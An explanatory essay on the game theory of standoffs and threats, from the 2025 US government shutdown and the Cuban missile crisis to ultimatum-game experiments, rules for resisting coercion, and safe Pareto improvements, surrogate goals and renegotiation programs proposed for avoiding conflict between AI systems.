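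### The US government shutdown of 2025

Most of the US government has to stop work if Congress doesn't approve its funding in time. In March 2025, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, announced hours before the deadline that he would support a Republican funding bill. Other Democrats criticised him for giving way. When the next deadline came, on 30 September, the Democrats refused to provide the votes the Republicans needed in the Senate unless the bill extended health insurance subsidies due to expire at the end of the year. President Trump refused to negotiate until the government had reopened. The shutdown began on 1 October and lasted 43 days.

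Once the deadline had passed, the dispute became a war of attrition. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *A Quantitative Analysis of the Effects of the Government Shutdown* (2025), the costs of a shutdown would grow as follows:

| Length | Federal spending delayed | Output lost for good |
|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | $33 billion | $7 billion |
| Six weeks | $54 billion | $11 billion |
| Eight weeks | $74 billion | $14 billion |

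About 650,000 federal employees had to stay at home and another 600,000 had to work without being paid on time. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2025 (FY2026) Government Shutdown* (2026) adds that 10,000 small businesses could not get $5.3 billion in loans, and cites an industry estimate that travel businesses lost $1 billion a week.

Neither party suffered most of this damage itself. The politicians weighed the blame they expected for the damage against the blame they expected for giving in, and the Democrats had just seen Schumer blamed for yielding. The shutdown was also easier to tolerate because federal workers could expect to get their missing pay later and the stock market rose while the government was closed. It also left October's unemployment rate unknown, because the officials who collect the data were not working.

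The parties also had reasons to describe the damage differently. The White House put the loss at about $15 billion a week. The Congressional Budget Office expected a six-week shutdown to reduce output by $28 billion in the last quarter of the year, most of which would be recovered later. These figures don't measure exactly the same thing, but the White House, as a party to the dispute, had a reason to stress the harm it blamed on the Democrats.

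If the prize were worth six days of costs to each side, a war of attrition would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 43 days. For the average length to be 43 days, the prize would have to be worth 86 days of costs. One shutdown can't confirm the model, but this one's length suggests that both parties cared far more about winning than about the cost of each day of closure.

The Democrats yielded on 10 November, when enough of their senators changed sides for a revised bill to pass. Trump signed it two days later. The bill gave federal workers their back pay, and the Democrats got a promise that the Senate would vote on the subsidies in December. *On the shutdown* (Lou, 2026) reports that the vote failed 51 to 48.

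The Democrats tried again after the defeat. Two more shutdowns followed in 2026, both over immigration enforcement. The first lasted four days. The second affected only the Department of Homeland Security but lasted 76 days.

### Telling a bluff from real resolve

Public statements are the least reliable sign of whether a side will yield. On 22 October 1962, before Kennedy announced the blockade, the Soviet leadership decided not to let the crisis lead to war. Three days later it was willing to withdraw the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba. The Americans did not know about these private decisions, and during the same days Khrushchev called the blockade "banditry" and said that Soviet ships would ignore it.

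An action is better evidence of determination if a bluffer would lose more by taking it than a determined opponent would, but the other side has to see it and understand it. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviets ordered the ships carrying their most sensitive weapons to stop or turn back. Dixit and colleagues say that the Americans mainly noticed the other ships, which were still sailing towards the blockade with oil and ordinary cargo. Khrushchev saw that the US Navy was letting civilian ships through and that an American columnist had suggested trading the missiles in Turkey. He took both as signs of weakness and asked for more in a second letter. Kennedy's advisers guessed that hardliners had forced Khrushchev to change his terms, or that he had lost power, but the Soviet leadership had discussed and approved both letters.

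How long an opponent has held out is better evidence of stubbornness. Suppose the prize is 6, each side loses 1 for every day it waits, and 10% of opponents are stubborn. If your opponent hasn't yielded after six days, the chance that they are stubborn is 27%, and after 12 days it is 74%. But this assumes you know how much they lose by waiting. An opponent who hardly feels they are losing anything can hold out for a long time and still intend to yield. The Democrats held out for 43 days and then yielded without getting the subsidies.

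An opponent's past behaviour can also be misleading. Khrushchev thought Kennedy was weak because of Kennedy's behaviour in 1961, at their meeting in Vienna and during the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Anyone who judged the Democrats by their retreat in March 2025 would have expected another quick one in October. A side that suffered badly for yielding once may be less willing to yield again.

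The record of who yielded may also be wrong. The American promise to remove the missiles from Turkey stayed secret until declassified documents revealed it, according to Duck of Minerva. Until then, people who relied on the public account could believe that Kennedy had won simply by standing firm.

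## Answering an ultimatum

A government that receives an ultimatum has to choose between bad terms and an outcome worse for both sides. Giving in looks sensible once the demand has arrived, but a government known for giving in can expect more demands.

### The ultimatum game

Economists study this choice with the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to divide $10 between himself and a responder. If the responder accepts, they split the money that way. If he refuses, neither gets anything.

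Suppose the players can divide the money only into whole dollars, will never meet again, and care only about their own earnings. If the responder is offered $1, he gets $1 by accepting and nothing by refusing, so he accepts. A proposer who foresees this offers $1 and keeps $9. He might even offer nothing, since the responder would then have no reason to refuse. Solving a game from its last move in this way is called backward induction, and it also explains why Column swerves once Row has thrown out his steering wheel.

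The game has many other Nash equilibria. Suppose the responder plans to refuse anything below $5, and the proposer expects this. The proposer's best offer is then $5, and the plan costs the responder nothing because he never has to carry it out. A plan to refuse anything below $2 or $8 works the same way. Backward induction rules out all these plans because a responder who received a lower offer would lose money by refusing it.

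A responder who could bind himself to refuse low offers would do much better. *The Ultimatum Game*, an essay that uses $100 instead of $10, describes a responder who proves to the proposer that a contract will destroy $1,000 of the responder's money if he accepts less than $99, which leaves the proposer to choose between $1 and nothing.

### What people offer and refuse

Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first ultimatum experiment in 1982, and researchers have since run thousands more. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) reports that proposers offer 40% to 50% of the money on average, and that the most common offer is an equal split. Responders almost always accept such offers. They accept smaller ones less often, and rarely accept less than 20%. A few refuse offers of more than half.

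Responders refuse low offers so often that a proposer earns the most by offering 40% or 50%. So a selfish proposer and a fair-minded one could make the same offer. In a variant called the Yes-No game, the responder accepts or refuses without seeing the offer, so a low offer can't provoke a refusal. Proposers offered less in that game than in the usual one, but more than people give when the recipient can't refuse. Fear of refusal therefore seems to explain only part of their generosity.

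The refusals are harder to explain, because a responder who turns down $2 gives up $2 to leave the proposer with nothing. Carelessness may lead to more refusals of small offers, where a mistake costs the responder little, but responders also refuse substantial offers too often for carelessness to explain all the refusals.

Güth and Kocher conclude that responders compare their share with the proposer's and resent getting much less. How small a share they resent depends on how the players got their roles. In most experiments the money is a windfall, so neither player has a better claim to it. When Güth and Reinhard Tietz auctioned the roles, people paid about twice as much to be the proposer as to be the responder, and the typical offer fell to about a third. Equal splits also became less common when the people with better quiz scores got to be proposers.

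Emotion also affects how people respond. Responders refuse fewer unfair offers when they have to wait before answering and more when they have to answer quickly, though the effect of time pressure disappears with repetition. Brain scans show more activity in a region associated with emotion when people refuse an unfair offer.

Inexperience is a less convincing explanation. If people refused only because they hadn't thought the game through, practice should teach them to accept. But when people played 100 rounds against changing opponents, they quickly settled on equal splits. A review of many experiments also found that responders accepted fewer low offers as they gained experience. However, one study found that imperfect learning mattered about as much as fairness.

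Applying these refusal rates to a real crisis is risky. The size of the prize usually makes little difference in the laboratory, but in a 2011 study, people refused less often as the stakes rose. A government that would have to fight a war if it refused might accept terms that a student with $2 at stake would reject. It might also refuse terms that look generous to an outsider, if it believes it already owns what the other side is offering to share.

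### When both sides fix their demands first

The responder in an ultimatum game sees the demand before answering it. If each side must commit to a demand before learning the other's, the game can become Chicken. This is a version of the demand game, which John Nash studied in the 1950s. Suppose each side demands either $6 or $4 of the $10. If the demands add up to more than $10, both sides get nothing. Otherwise, each side gets what it demanded and they split any remainder.

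| | Column demands 4 | Column demands 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Row demands 4 | 5, 5 | 4, 6 |
| Row demands 6 | 6, 4 | 0, 0 |

The payoffs are ordered as in Chicken, with T = 6, R = 5, S = 4 and P = 0. In the mixed equilibrium, each side demands $6 with probability 1/5, so talks fail 4% of the time. Each side gets $4.80 on average.

If the possible demands are $9 and $1 instead, each side demands $9 with probability 4/5. Talks fail 64% of the time, and each side averages only $1.80. Each side holds out more often because it has less to lose and more to gain. If the other side also holds out, it loses only the $1 it would have got by giving way. If the other side gives way, it gains $4 by holding out, compared with $1 under the earlier demands.

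*The Ultimatum Game* describes a similar contest over $100. A "Hardliner" always insists on $99, a "Compromiser" will settle for $1 if necessary, and two Compromisers get $50 each. In the mixed equilibrium, each player is a Hardliner 98% of the time, so two Hardliners meet and waste the whole $100 in 96% of games. The essay is therefore too optimistic when it calls this contest much easier than the Prisoner's Dilemma on the grounds that three of the four outcomes waste no money.

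The danger is much smaller if the sides can also demand exactly $5. If each expects the other to do so, neither gains by changing, since asking for $6 would get a side nothing and asking for $4 would get it $4.50. Drivers in Chicken have no such option, since each would rather go straight if the other is going to swerve. But the equal split is safe only if both sides expect it, because if one demands $5 and the other $6, both get nothing.

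An experiment that Güth and Kocher describe combined the two games. Both players chose a number, and chance decided whether the responder's number was the least he would accept, as in an ultimatum game, or a fixed demand. In theory, the responder's share should rise from almost nothing to half as a fixed demand becomes more likely. In the experiment, people mostly split the money equally whatever the odds. This result is encouraging for disputes over money that nobody has a special claim to, but both players could see that half was the obvious share.

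### Three ways to reply

Suppose the proposer in the $10 ultimatum game knows how the responder will answer. If the responder always accepts, the proposer keeps $9. If the responder refuses anything below $5, the proposer does best by offering $5. But that responder will also refuse $4 from a proposer who is stubborn or has honestly misjudged what is fair, and both players will then get nothing because of a $1 difference.

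Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and decision theory, has suggested sometimes accepting unfair offers. The responder decides what would be fair, then accepts a worse offer just rarely enough that the proposer gains nothing, on average, by making it. Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* extends this rule to threats of all kinds.

Suppose $5 is fair and the proposer offers $4. He would keep $6 if the responder accepted, so the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6. This gives the proposer an average of just under $5, less than he would get by offering an equal split. The table shows the highest acceptance rates the rule allows.

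| Offer | Proposer keeps | Accept just under | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $6 | 83% | $3.33 |
| $3 | $7 | 71% | $2.14 |
| $2 | $8 | 62.5% | $1.25 |
| $1 | $9 | 56% | $0.56 |

At exactly these rates, the proposer would average $5 from any of the four offers and lose nothing by being greedy, so the responder must refuse slightly more often. Yudkowsky makes this added chance of refusal a little larger for greedier offers, so that the proposer's average keeps falling as he asks for more.

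A reader of Samin's essay proposed a simpler rule, accepting each offer with a probability equal to the share offered. This also makes an equal split the proposer's best choice, but it wastes far more money because the responder would accept $4 only 40% of the time and reject half of all equal splits.

People are much harsher than Yudkowsky's rule requires. They rarely accept less than 20% of the money, whereas someone following the rule would accept a 10% offer more than half the time. This may make sense if proposers don't know whom they are facing. A proposer who thinks some responders accept anything can profit from a low offer even if the rest follow the rule.

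### The rule in Chicken

Samin applies the rule to a game of Chicken in which a driver who wins gets 5 and a driver who yields alone gets −1. They get 0 each if both yield and −100 each if they crash. Samin takes 2 as the fair payoff because each driver would average 2 if they tossed a coin to decide who yields.

Suppose the other driver has committed to going straight. If you swerve 97% of the time, his average is 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100, or 1.85. He would have done better to agree to the coin toss. Your own average is −0.97 − 3, or −3.97, which is far better than the −100 from always refusing but worse than the −1 from always swerving.

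The rule also applies to the standard table. If 7 each is fair, a driver who commits to going straight should average less than 7. He gets 9 if you swerve and 0 if you don't, so you have to refuse to swerve more than 2/9 of the time. Your average against him is then about 2.33, compared with 3 for always swerving. You must also be willing to swerve when he does, although you could get 9 by going straight.

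In all these examples, once an opponent makes a demand, following the rule leaves you worse off than giving in. The rule is better overall only if it prevents enough demands. The next table assumes that everyone would make the demand if you always gave in. The last two columns show what share of these opponents a policy must deter to be better than giving in.

| Demand | Give in | Follow the rule | Always refuse | Fair outcome | Share the rule must deter | Share refusing must deter |
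|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer of $4 | 4 | 3.33 | 0 | 5 | 40% | 80% |
| Offer of $1 | 1 | 0.56 | 0 | 5 | 10% | 20% |
| Going straight, standard table | 3 | 2.33 | 0 | 7 | 14% | 43% |
| Going straight, Samin's game | −1 | −3.97 | −100 | 2 | 50% | 97% |

The rule works best when a refusal hurts the other side much more than it hurts you. Turning down $1 costs the responder $1 and the proposer $9. In Samin's game, you lose 99 points by refusing and the other driver loses 105, so refusing hurts you almost as much as it hurts him.

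A worse crash doesn't reduce the average loss from following the rule. If a crash were worth −1,000 to each driver, you would need to refuse only 0.3% of the time, but your payoff would still average about −4. The loss is largest for a driver who would suffer more in a crash than his opponent would. If a crash is worth −100 to you and only −10 to the other driver, you have to refuse at least 20% of the time. Your average payoff is then about −21, and the rule has to deter 87% of opponents to be worth following.

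### What the rule needs

You can't set the right refusal rate without knowing the other side's payoffs. Suppose you swerve 97% of the time in Samin's game, but a crash is worth −50 to the other driver instead of −100. He then averages 3.35 by threatening you, which beats the coin toss. Opponents therefore have a reason to exaggerate how bad a collision would be for them, so that you will refuse less often.

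Samin advises you not to give in if you know nothing about the other side's payoffs. If you know something about them, you can give in with a probability low enough that you are sure the other side doesn't gain by making the threat. This may be good advice when refusing costs a few dollars. But when a collision would be a catastrophe, it has you take the greatest risk of one when you know nothing about the other side's payoffs.

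The other side must also be able to see the policy. A driver who swerves 97% of the time has a 54% chance of swerving in 20 encounters in a row, so his record may look the same as that of someone who always swerves. He could announce his policy, but a driver who doesn't intend to follow it could make the same announcement.

You also have to follow through when the random draw comes up "refuse", even though you can still get −1 by swerving and can expect −100 if you don't. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) studies a person who demands money under threat and can't bind himself to anything. It finds that he can't get any money if carrying out the threat would leave him worse off. The same reasoning applies to a threat to refuse. Responders in laboratories do carry out such threats without binding themselves, but only small sums are at stake. One reader of Samin's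 essay wondered how anyone could tell the public they were following such a rule without being accused of gambling with lives.

The rule doesn't apply to every unpleasant demand. A bank that says it will repossess your house if you stop paying the mortgage is not bluffing, because repossession is in its own interest. Refusing to pay wouldn't make it stop lending on those terms. Samin agrees that this isn't a threat in the relevant sense, provided that nobody arranged for the bank to benefit from repossession in order to make you pay.

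### Offers that come back improved

The rule works for a final offer, but a proposer whose offer is refused can often make another. If the responder judges each offer separately, the proposer can start at $1, then try $2, and so on. He never has to give more than a fair share, and the responder will often accept much less.

The responder might decide to accept only $5 after refusing an unfair offer. The proposer can still take advantage of this by opening with $1, which the responder accepts about 5/9 of the time, and offering $5 if he refuses. The proposer then averages about $7.20 and the responder about $2.80.

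Samin suggests refusing all early offers and applying the rule only when the other side will go no further. This requires recognising a last offer, which isn't easy when many agreements come just before a deadline. A buyer can also have an honest reason for making a new offer. He may walk away, find the alternatives worse than he expected, and return with a higher price. Readers of Samin's essay pointed out that a seller often can't distinguish this from a tactic, and that a seller who refuses to reopen talks will miss good deals.

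Theory is not much help with repeated offers, because the answer can depend on tiny details. In a version from *The Ultimatum Game*, the proposer can make a new offer after each refusal, but the $100 shrinks by $2 each time. The essay works backwards and finds that the proposer should offer $50 at once if the responder refuses whenever he would do equally well by accepting. If the responder accepts in those cases, the same reasoning lets the proposer keep the whole $100.

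People don't reason backwards in ultimatum games. Güth and Tietz ran a version with two rounds in which the responder could refuse the first offer and make the second. When a refusal reduced the money by only a tenth, the first proposer should have asked for about a tenth of the original sum, since the responder could get nearly all the rest by waiting. First proposers almost never asked for so little. When a refusal destroyed nine-tenths of the money, players who reached the second round mostly tried to hurt each other, according to Güth and Kocher. Responders in other experiments turned down unfair first offers even when they couldn't earn as much later.

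### When the sides disagree about what is fair

Yudkowsky designed his rule for people with different ideas of fairness. They lose little under it when they nearly agree, but the losses grow quickly as their views diverge. Suppose each side thinks $6 of the $10 is its fair share, so the proposer offers $4. The responder thinks the proposer deserves only $4, so he accepts with a probability just under 4/6, which keeps the proposer's average just under $4. About a third of offers fail, and the responder averages about $2.67. An even split would have given them $5 each.

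| What each side thinks is fair for itself | Offers that fail |
|---|---|
| $5 | 0% |
| $5.50 | 18% |
| $6 | 33% |
| $7 | 57% |
| $8 | 75% |

In Chicken, the sides can disagree about who should yield. For example, the two governments with rival claims to a fishing ground each think the other deserves a payoff of 3 in the standard table. If one sends in its boats and can't recall them, the other must refuse to yield more than two-thirds of the time to keep its rival's average payoff below 3, which makes the rule almost as dangerous as never giving in.

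Such disagreements are easy to produce. Proposers who earned their role by doing well in a quiz took a larger share, which Güth and Kocher describe as a self-serving bias. People who share a symmetric idea of fairness can still disagree, since the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both symmetric but divide the motorcyclist's and truck driver's gains differently.

People might learn to agree on what is fair. In the story Yudkowsky uses to explain the rule, children play many rounds and refuse less often as they come to share an idea of fairness. They don't take a refusal as an insult, because they know the other child is only following the rule.

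A reader of Samin's essay asked whether it is safe to change your idea of fairness when others keep refusing your offers, since an opponent could refuse on purpose to make you ask for less. Samin replied that children can change theirs when dealing with other children, but that an adult dealing with aliens probably shouldn't, and certainly shouldn't move towards an unequal split. Following this advice protects you from manipulation, but if both sides follow it and each starts out thinking $6 is fair for itself, they will keep losing a third of their deals.

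### When the threat came before the rule

The rule can deter only opponents who consider it before making a demand. Some will already have committed themselves, expecting the other side to give in. DiGiovanni raised this problem with Samin in an exchange beneath DiGiovanni's *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), a research plan for preventing conflict between AI systems. Samin's argument shows that threatening someone you know follows the rule is a mistake. But the threat may have been a good bet if the threatener expected a different policy when he committed to it.

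In Samin's game, a threatener averages 1.85 against drivers who follow the rule and 5 against drivers who always swerve. If he thinks more than about 5% of drivers always swerve, he expects to do better by threatening everyone than by accepting the coin toss.

Samin holds that it shouldn't matter who committed first, because you can answer as an updateless driver would. If your opponent behaves like a stone with "Threat" written on it, you should respond to that behavior and ignore the opponent's inner workings.

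A reader objected that a driver who sees a boulder rolling towards him should swerve. But if drivers swerve for boulders, opponents have a reason to make themselves as unthinking as boulders. Samin answered that you should swerve for a natural boulder, but not if someone made the boulder, or turned himself into one, because he expected drivers to swerve. Another reader noted that companies do something like this when they use customer service staff who have no power to grant refunds. On Samin's view, you should treat the staff's refusal as the company's decision.

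The answer works if opponents can predict how you will treat them. If an opponent predicts wrongly and commits, you still face the same choice between −1 and a gamble that averages −3.97. You also have to tell an artificial boulder from a natural one, and anyone who makes a boulder will try to pass it off as natural.

The threatener can use the same argument. He can ignore your policy and expect you to adjust to his, as DiGiovanni points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. A researcher from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, made a similar point to Samin. The researcher thought that some differences, such as an agreement to resist together, might still favour the targets of threats, but that others might favour the threateners.

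A responder who refuses more often can deter some threateners who overestimate how often people give in. In Samin's game, refusing 5.8% of the time instead of 3% is enough to deter a threatener who thinks that half of all drivers always swerve. If the threat comes anyway, the higher refusal rate lowers the responder's average payoff from −3.97 to about −6.7. No refusal rate can deter a threatener who is certain that everybody gives in.

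## Making a collision less costly and a retreat easier

Refusing more often can deter threats, but it doesn't change the payoffs. The two sides, or an outsider who wants to prevent a collision, can change them so that yielding hurts less or a collision does less harm.

### Paying the side that yields

Suppose the drivers sign a binding contract under which the winner pays x points to the driver who yielded. The winner then gets 9 − x and the other gets 3 + x. Without the contract, going straight against a driver who swerves earns 2 points more than swerving, so a payment of 2 removes the gain. With any larger payment, swerving is better whatever the other driver does. Both drivers then swerve and get 7 each, so neither has to pay.

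Smaller payments also help. By the usual formula, each driver goes straight with probability (2 − x)/5.

| Winner pays | Each goes straight | Chance of a collision | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 16% | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 9% | 5.95 |
| 1 | 20% | 4% | 6.4 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 1% | 6.75 |
| More than 2 | 0% | 0% | 7 |

A payment from an outsider reduces the chance of a collision by less. If a third party gives 2 points to a driver who yields alone, the chance falls only to 8.2%, because the winner still keeps his full 9 points.

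The winner can also compensate the loser with a concession, which works best if the winner gives up little and the loser values it highly. A concession that takes 1 point from the winner and gives 3 to the loser cuts the chance of a collision to 2%, compared with 4% for a payment of 1 point in money.

A winner has no reason to pay once he has won, so the loser will want somebody else to hold the money in advance. A driver who is sure that he is about to win 9 may also refuse to sign a contract that gives him 7.

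Paying people to retreat can also attract some who would otherwise have stayed out of trouble. Suppose two drivers can each get 6 points by staying at home. They won't set out to play a game worth 5.4. But if an outsider pays more than 1 point to anyone who yields alone, the game is worth more than 6 and both set out. With a payment of 2, they crash 8.2% of the time, whereas without it they would have stayed at home. The outsider could offer to pay only in disputes that have already begun, but would then have to convince everyone that it won't pay in disputes that start later.

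### Withdrawing in steps

When two sides want to withdraw together, each worries that the other will stay. They can make staying less tempting by withdrawing a little at a time.

Suppose two armies face each other in a disputed strip ten kilometres wide, and the payoffs for each kilometre are a tenth of those in the standard table. Each side gets 0.7 for a kilometre that both leave. If only one leaves, it gets 0.3 and the other gets 0.9. The armies agree to leave nine kilometres together and toss a coin for the tenth. If a side stays in a kilometre it should have left, it must then give up all the remaining kilometres by itself.

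A side that stays behind on the ninth kilometre gains 0.2 but gives up the tenth, where it then gets 0.3 instead of the 0.6 it would average from a coin toss. Staying behind earlier loses even more. If both sides keep to the agreement, each gets 6.9 on average, almost as much as the 7 from a single joint withdrawal that neither could trust.

Splitting a dispute into small steps helps only if a fight over one kilometre stays small. If any clash could grow into a full war, each step is as dangerous as the whole dispute. Splitting also doesn't help if the two sides want something they can't divide.

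### Retreating without humiliation

Much of what a side loses by yielding may be reputation rather than the thing in dispute. Athenarium's *The Game of Chicken* draws on Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, which distinguishes disputes where retreat gives a rival a real strategic advantage from those where status or "face" is at stake. Schelling described face as "the interdependence of a country's commitments", meaning that if a government backs down once, others may expect it to back down elsewhere. He advised governments not to stake their prestige on unworthy enterprises and, when an adversary has to retreat, to help him separate his prestige from the dispute.

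A way out that doesn't look like surrender can change both players' payoffs. Suppose 2 of the points a driver loses by yielding alone are due to humiliation, and 1 of the winner's 9 points comes from being seen to win. If both can claim success, yielding alone is worth 5 and winning 8. Each driver then goes straight one time in six, and they collide 2.8% of the time. If winning were still worth 9, they would collide 8.2% of the time, so a winner who doesn't publicize the win makes the next standoff safer.

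The side that yields needs a reason that won't apply to every later dispute. In a minor quarrel, it can say it is obeying a law, a custom or a higher authority. Rival superpowers have no authority above them, but Schelling noticed that Khrushchev could present his retreat over Cuba as a step away from war rather than a surrender to Kennedy.

A face-saving way to retreat makes it harder for a side to commit itself. Union leaders who stir up their members before wage talks want retreat to be humiliating, because that makes their demand believable. They have little use for a way to save face until they think they might lose.

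A mediator can change the terms as well as recommend moves. In December 1978, Argentina and Chile came close to war over three islands near the Beagle Channel, at the southern tip of South America. Argentina had already rejected an arbitration award that gave the islands to Chile. Both governments then accepted Pope John Paul II as mediator. Their 1984 treaty left Chile with the islands but limited its claims to the surrounding sea. Argentina got something it valued, and yielding to the Pope was easier than yielding to Chile. The mediation's effect is hard to judge, because Argentina's military government, which had prepared for war, lost the Falklands War in 1982 and had fallen by the time of the treaty.

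### When a softer collision leaves both sides worse off

Now suppose a collision is worth −10 to each driver, and both fit airbags that raise this to 0. Before the airbags, they crashed in 1.8% of meetings. If they keep driving the same way, each scores 10 points more in every crash, and his average rises from 6.47 to 6.64.

But the airbags also make going straight less frightening. If the drivers settle at the new mixed equilibrium, they are back to the standard table's 16% chance of a crash and average payoff of only 5.4. Two governments that agree to keep any war between them limited could run into the same problem.

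Airbags are still worthwhile if brake failures and other accidents are common enough, because they help in those crashes whatever the drivers choose. They also do no harm if both drivers always follow a convention, since their choices then never lead to a crash.

### Bargaining as if the collision were still severe

The drivers would do best if they had the airbags but drove as if they didn't. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) proposed a way to achieve something like this. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change that leaves every player at least as well off as before, no matter how they would have played without it.

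In one example, two countries want the same desert, which has oil under it. Each parliament appoints a representative to decide whether to demand the desert or yield it. The representatives can also raise armies. A country with an army can invade a country that has none, so by default both raise armies. If both then demand the desert, they go to war.

| | Bobbesia yields | Bobbesia demands |
|---|---|---|
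| Aliceland yields | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | −3, −3 |

The improvement works like this:

1. Each parliament tells its representative not to raise an army, on condition that the other parliament does the same.
2. Without armies, two rival demands lead to a quarrel but no war. The quarrel is worth 1 to each country.
3. Each parliament tells its representative to treat the quarrel as if it were worth −3. It could do this by cutting the representative's pay as much as it would have done after a war.
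4. The representatives now face the same choice as before, so they should make demands just as often.
5. When both make demands, each country gets 1 instead of −3.

In the mixed equilibrium, each representative makes a demand 25% of the time, so war would have broken out 6.25% of the time. The scheme raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments don't need to know or agree on these figures. A country that expects to win 2 would reject a fixed compromise worth 1, but it can accept this scheme because it still gets 2 if its rival yields.

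The argument assumes that the representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and the scale of their payoffs. Both assumptions seem reasonable for a representative who cares only about his pay. A representative who also cares about his country may make more demands because he knows that the quarrel is harmless.

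Oesterheld and Conitzer also warn that real drivers may be admired for accepting a grave risk. If a scheme removes the risk, winning may no longer be worth 9.

### How a surrogate goal works

The same idea can protect an agent from threats by giving it an extra goal that doesn't matter, so that threats will be aimed at that goal. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann published the first post about it in 2017.

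Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, imagines that Bob might threaten to kill Alice unless she gives him money. Alice protects herself as follows:

1. Before Bob threatens her, she adds a new goal to the ones she has. She now also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across.
2. She shows Bob that the change is real.
3. Bob now threatens to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her.
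4. Alice gives in exactly as often as she would have done to a death threat.
5. If she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, the result is a useless lump of platinum and Alice is still alive.

With the payoffs of Samin's game, giving in is worth −1 to Alice, and a threat that Bob carries out is worth −100 to each side. If Alice refuses 3% of the time, she averages −3.97 without the surrogate goal and −0.97 with it, measured by her original goals. If making the sphere is as bad for Bob as killing her would have been, he still averages 1.85 and has no more reason to threaten her than before.

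That last condition is hard to get right. Killing people is illegal and making platinum spheres isn't, so Bob may find the new threat easier to carry out. He would then make more threats, and Alice would lose more money. If the new threat is less attractive than the old one, Bob may ignore the sphere, or punish Alice for changing her goals. Baumann therefore wants a surrogate goal that is as easy to threaten as the original one. Alice can't simply calculate this, because Bob knows more than she does about the downsides each threat would have for him. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this problem, including downsides such as damage to Bob's reputation.

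The new goal must also be separate from the old one. If Alice chose "prevent murder", Bob could threaten both goals at once by threatening to kill her. A single sphere may not be enough, since a threatener who wants to raise the stakes might add a death threat. Baumann suggests Alice should care about the size of the sphere, so that Bob can raise the stakes by making a bigger one instead.

After the change, Alice has a reason to hide her new goal, because Bob can use it against her. She may even want to replace it with another meaningless goal, since she now really cares about spheres. So she has to reveal the change before making it and bind herself to keep it. Few people could do this, but Baumann thinks it is more realistic for AI systems, whose designers could include the surrogate goal from the start.

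### How a renegotiation program works

A *renegotiation program* doesn't change what an agent wants. It changes what happens when two plans clash. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study players who each submit a computer program that can read the other's code. Each program contains a default plan and a rule for replacing bad outcomes with better ones. It runs as follows:

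1. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it follows its default plan.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both followed their default plans.
3. If both programs would replace that outcome with the same improvement, it plays its part in the improvement.
4. If they would replace it with different ones, it follows its default plan.

If both drivers' default is to go straight and both programs replace a collision with two swerves, each driver gets 7 instead of 0. If Row's default is to go straight and Column's is to swerve, Row still gets 9 and Column still gets 3, because no other outcome is better for both.

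DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each side is willing to use such a program if it is sure that the other won't punish it for doing so. That is, if renegotiation fails, the other program must respond exactly as it would have to the default plan alone. Being willing to renegotiate can then help a player and never leaves it worse off. The proof also assumes that a player who expects to do equally well either way will choose to renegotiate.

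The drivers may still disagree about the replacement. Row might want every collision replaced with a win for Row, while Column might want a win for Column. If both insist, they crash. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* calls the general difficulty "incompatibility problems all the way down", because any method of settling a dispute favours somebody.

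DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. Each program specifies a set of outcomes it would accept and can adjust the set after reading the other program. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap.

Row can then safely add outcomes in which Column gets only 3, because Column could have got 3 by yielding, so the offer doesn't reward him for holding out. If Column makes the same kind of offer, each is sure of averaging at least 3. For the offer to be in each driver's interest, he must be sure that the other will respond only by adding similar outcomes to his own set, not by withdrawing any.

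An average of 3 is better than a certain collision, but with only the four outcomes in the standard table, any lottery that gives both drivers exactly 3 on average has at least a 50% chance of a collision. To lower that risk, the drivers would need a less violent way of losing points, or would have to agree on something better than 3. The proof also assumes that both sides know all the payoffs and can read each other's code perfectly.

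### Promises that others can check afterwards

It is hard to verify that a representative really dreads a harmless quarrel, or that Alice cares about platinum. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for improvements that need only promises about actions, which a court or the other side can check afterwards.

One method is a *token game*. Both sides write down their moves, reveal them at the same time, and then do whatever they agreed in advance to do for that combination. In the paper's example, two countries dispute a sea passage, and each can send its navy or merely announce a claim. If both announce claims, each gets 2. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, they go to war and each gets −10.

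The countries could also claim the whole passage, including each other's waters. Neither would do this by default, but if both did and only one sent its navy, the payoffs would be 8 and −1, which is a higher total. By agreeing to lotteries that include this outcome, they can turn every payoff v into 0.6v + 2. The winner still gets 5, but the loser gets 2 instead of 0, and if both make announcements, each gets 3.2. A war would be worth −4 by this rule, although the paper's table has −5.5. Since the rule only rescales the payoffs, the countries should write down the moves they would otherwise have made.

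The drivers in the standard table can't do this. Raising one driver's payoff from 9, 7 or 3 would lower the other's, so those payoffs have to stay the same. The only rescaling that preserves them also leaves the collision at 0.

The drivers can do better if they can prove what they would have done without an agreement. For example, each might already have planned to copy a particular public figure. They could then agree to follow those plans unless that would mean both going straight, in which case both would swerve.

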